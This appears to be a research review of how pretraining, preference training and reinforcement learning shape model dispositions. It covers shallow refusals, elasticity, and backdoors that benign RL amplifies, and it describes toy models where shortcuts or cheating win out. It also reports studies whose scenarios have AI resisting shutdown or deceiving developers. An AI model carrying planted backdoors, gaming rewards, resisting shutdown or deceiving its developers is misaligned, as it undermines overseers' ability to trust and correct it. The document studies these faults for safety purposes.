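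RLHF can hide a starting model's ability to write harmful text without removing it, partly because it penalises only responses that the model samples. A pretrained model that has begun a refusal will usually continue it, so making a few opening words more likely is enough to change the whole response. Once the model almost always opens with a refusal, it rarely samples a harmful response, and the reward model has few chances to penalise one.

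Better preference training can extend the change beyond a response's opening words. Qi and colleagues did this by adding training examples in which a response starts badly and then becomes a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that running DPO in stages lowered the probability of unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction across three models was 9.0 with staged DPO, compared with 3.3 with standard DPO.

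*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that harmful and harmless text become easier to tell apart from a model's internal activations as a response gets longer, so the information needed to stop is present even when the model keeps writing. Shallow refusals seem to come mainly from how developers carry out safety training, and the remedies that have worked change that training, not the pretrained model.

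### Drift back towards pretrained behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour when someone trains it further, a property they call elasticity. They compare the effect to springs joined end to end, where the stiffest spring stretches least. If $D_i$ is one of the datasets a model has learned from, $P_{D_i}$ the distribution of text in it and $P_\theta$ the model's own, their result is roughly

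$$|D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{D_i}) \approx \text{the same value for every dataset}$$

If pretraining used 1,000 times as much text as later tuning, a small amount of further training would worsen the model's fit to the tuning data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

The derivation assumes the model learned from all the datasets at once. Real models see the tuning data last, so the exact proportion is unlikely to hold. The experiments support the general tendency, and Ji and colleagues found that it grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that, in the same work, models trained on more examples of good behaviour performed better at first but got worse faster when later trained on bad examples. It also extends the theory to single examples, and argues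 that those furthest from the tuned model's own predictions do the most to return it to its earlier behaviour.

Elasticity matters to anyone who fine-tunes a finished assistant, because further training on something unrelated to safety can weaken the assistant's preference training. Behaviour learned in pretraining should be harder to remove.

### Planted behaviour that reinforcement learning strengthens

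Some faults survive because training rewards them. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to plant an unwanted behaviour in Qwen3 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. The behaviour appeared in at most 0.2% of tests after fine-tuning. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with untouched data and rewards, raised the rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on others.

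The planted behaviour earned higher rewards than the models' own attempts at the task, so reinforcement learning strengthened it like any other rare success. A developer testing the supervised model would have had to sample about 500 responses to expect to see it once. AI auditors didn't help much, since only 4.5% of the cases they flagged were real.

Training can also spread a trait that is not itself rewarded. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to imitate two invented characters. "Alice" answered science questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. After supervised training, the model responded as each character about half the time.

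The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, with a checker that rewarded correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. It had learned to refuse questions labelled B, which the reward never covered, because Alice refused them. Barzdukas and colleagues say the setup is artificial, but the same pattern appeared in other models of up to 27 billion parameters.

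### Why some traits spread

When two behaviours earn the same reward, the starting model can determine which one training favours. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows this with a small calculation for a model with a few possible behaviours, each controlled by one adjustable score. Each update is proportional to a behaviour's current probability, so the more likely of two equally rewarded behaviours increases its lead.

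Suppose a model starts with a 20% chance of solving a task honestly, a 10% chance of using a shortcut that earns the same reward, and a 70% chance of failing. When exact gradient training has reduced the failure rate to 1%, the honest solution has a probability of about 92.5% and the shortcut 6.5%, so their ratio has grown from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1. If the honest solution and the shortcut swapped starting probabilities, the shortcut would end up about 14 times as likely as the honest solution. Under a KL penalty, the optimum would keep the starting ratio, so dropping the penalty can strengthen the starting model's habits.

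A good start helps less when the fault earns a higher reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always succeeds. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. Chance also matters, because the first few sampled responses can send two runs from the same starting model in different directions. Geodesic's researchers stress that these toy models do not prove what happens in real language models.

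Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring such effects in real training. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it across several reinforcement learning setups.

Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward. In the toy model, enough task variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is rare at the start. If this holds in practice, making a bad trait rare before reinforcement learning is useful but doesn't guarantee that it stays rare.

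### Dispositions from text about AI

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, from research papers to stories about machines that turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. For two of the models, they added machine-written texts in which AI systems faced difficult choices and behaved either well or badly. These texts made up about 1% of the data.

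The test gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving its developers. The added texts described situations like those in the first group of scenarios but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the added texts | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
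| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same instruction tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. After this training, and with a system prompt that called for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the first group of scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

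After the same post-training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model pretrained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that more examples of bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

The 45% may partly reflect a small model with no settled preference, since a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The post-training data covered misuse and toxic language rather than shutdown or deception, so more relevant preference data might have narrowed the gap. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

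The approach can work with fairly few examples, though. With the good examples added only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, close to the 13.2% with about ten times as many added throughout. The approach lowered average scores on seven benchmarks of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

### Evidence that later training changes behaviour broadly

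Reinforcement learning can also improve behaviour well beyond the situations it covers. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The reward was based on criteria written for each conversation, rather than on human comparisons or a simple checker. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to users, and significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 tests was 9.1 points.

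When the added conversations were all about health, the model still did better on 17 tests outside health, including some for deception and cheating on code. The version trained on many subjects also held up better when the researchers later fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. This last result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models trained more thoroughly to behave well lose that behaviour faster, though the two studies used different models and methods.

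Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on two other models. They suspect that their training data weren't good enough for those models and that newer models have less room to improve. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that when reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, and on quite different data, a model's character can move far from where it began, for better or worse.

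These results weaken any claim that pretraining or instruction tuning permanently fixes a model's dispositions. They don't show that the starting model is unimportant, because Jagadeesh and colleagues trained both of their models from the same starting point and varied only the reinforcement learning.

### Choosing where to treat a fault

Developers can often tell in advance whether preference training will correct a fault by sampling the starting model to see how often it responds well, then checking whether labellers or the reward model reliably prefer those responses. With sycophancy, the model usually produces good responses often enough, but they are not reliably preferred, so developers need better comparisons. When the model lacks the facts it needs to respond well, improving the reward will not supply them.

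Dispositions such as a model's honesty about its own mistakes are worth training both late in pretraining and during reinforcement learning. Good examples late in pretraining can make the behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen, but the reward has to keep favouring it.

Planted behaviour is the strongest reason to act before reinforcement learning, because it can be too rare to notice and still spread quickly once training begins. Checking who wrote the supervised data, and removing what can't be traced, is safer than relying on tests of the tuned model. Some planted examples will still get through, so Zhang recommends watching the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning as well as after it.
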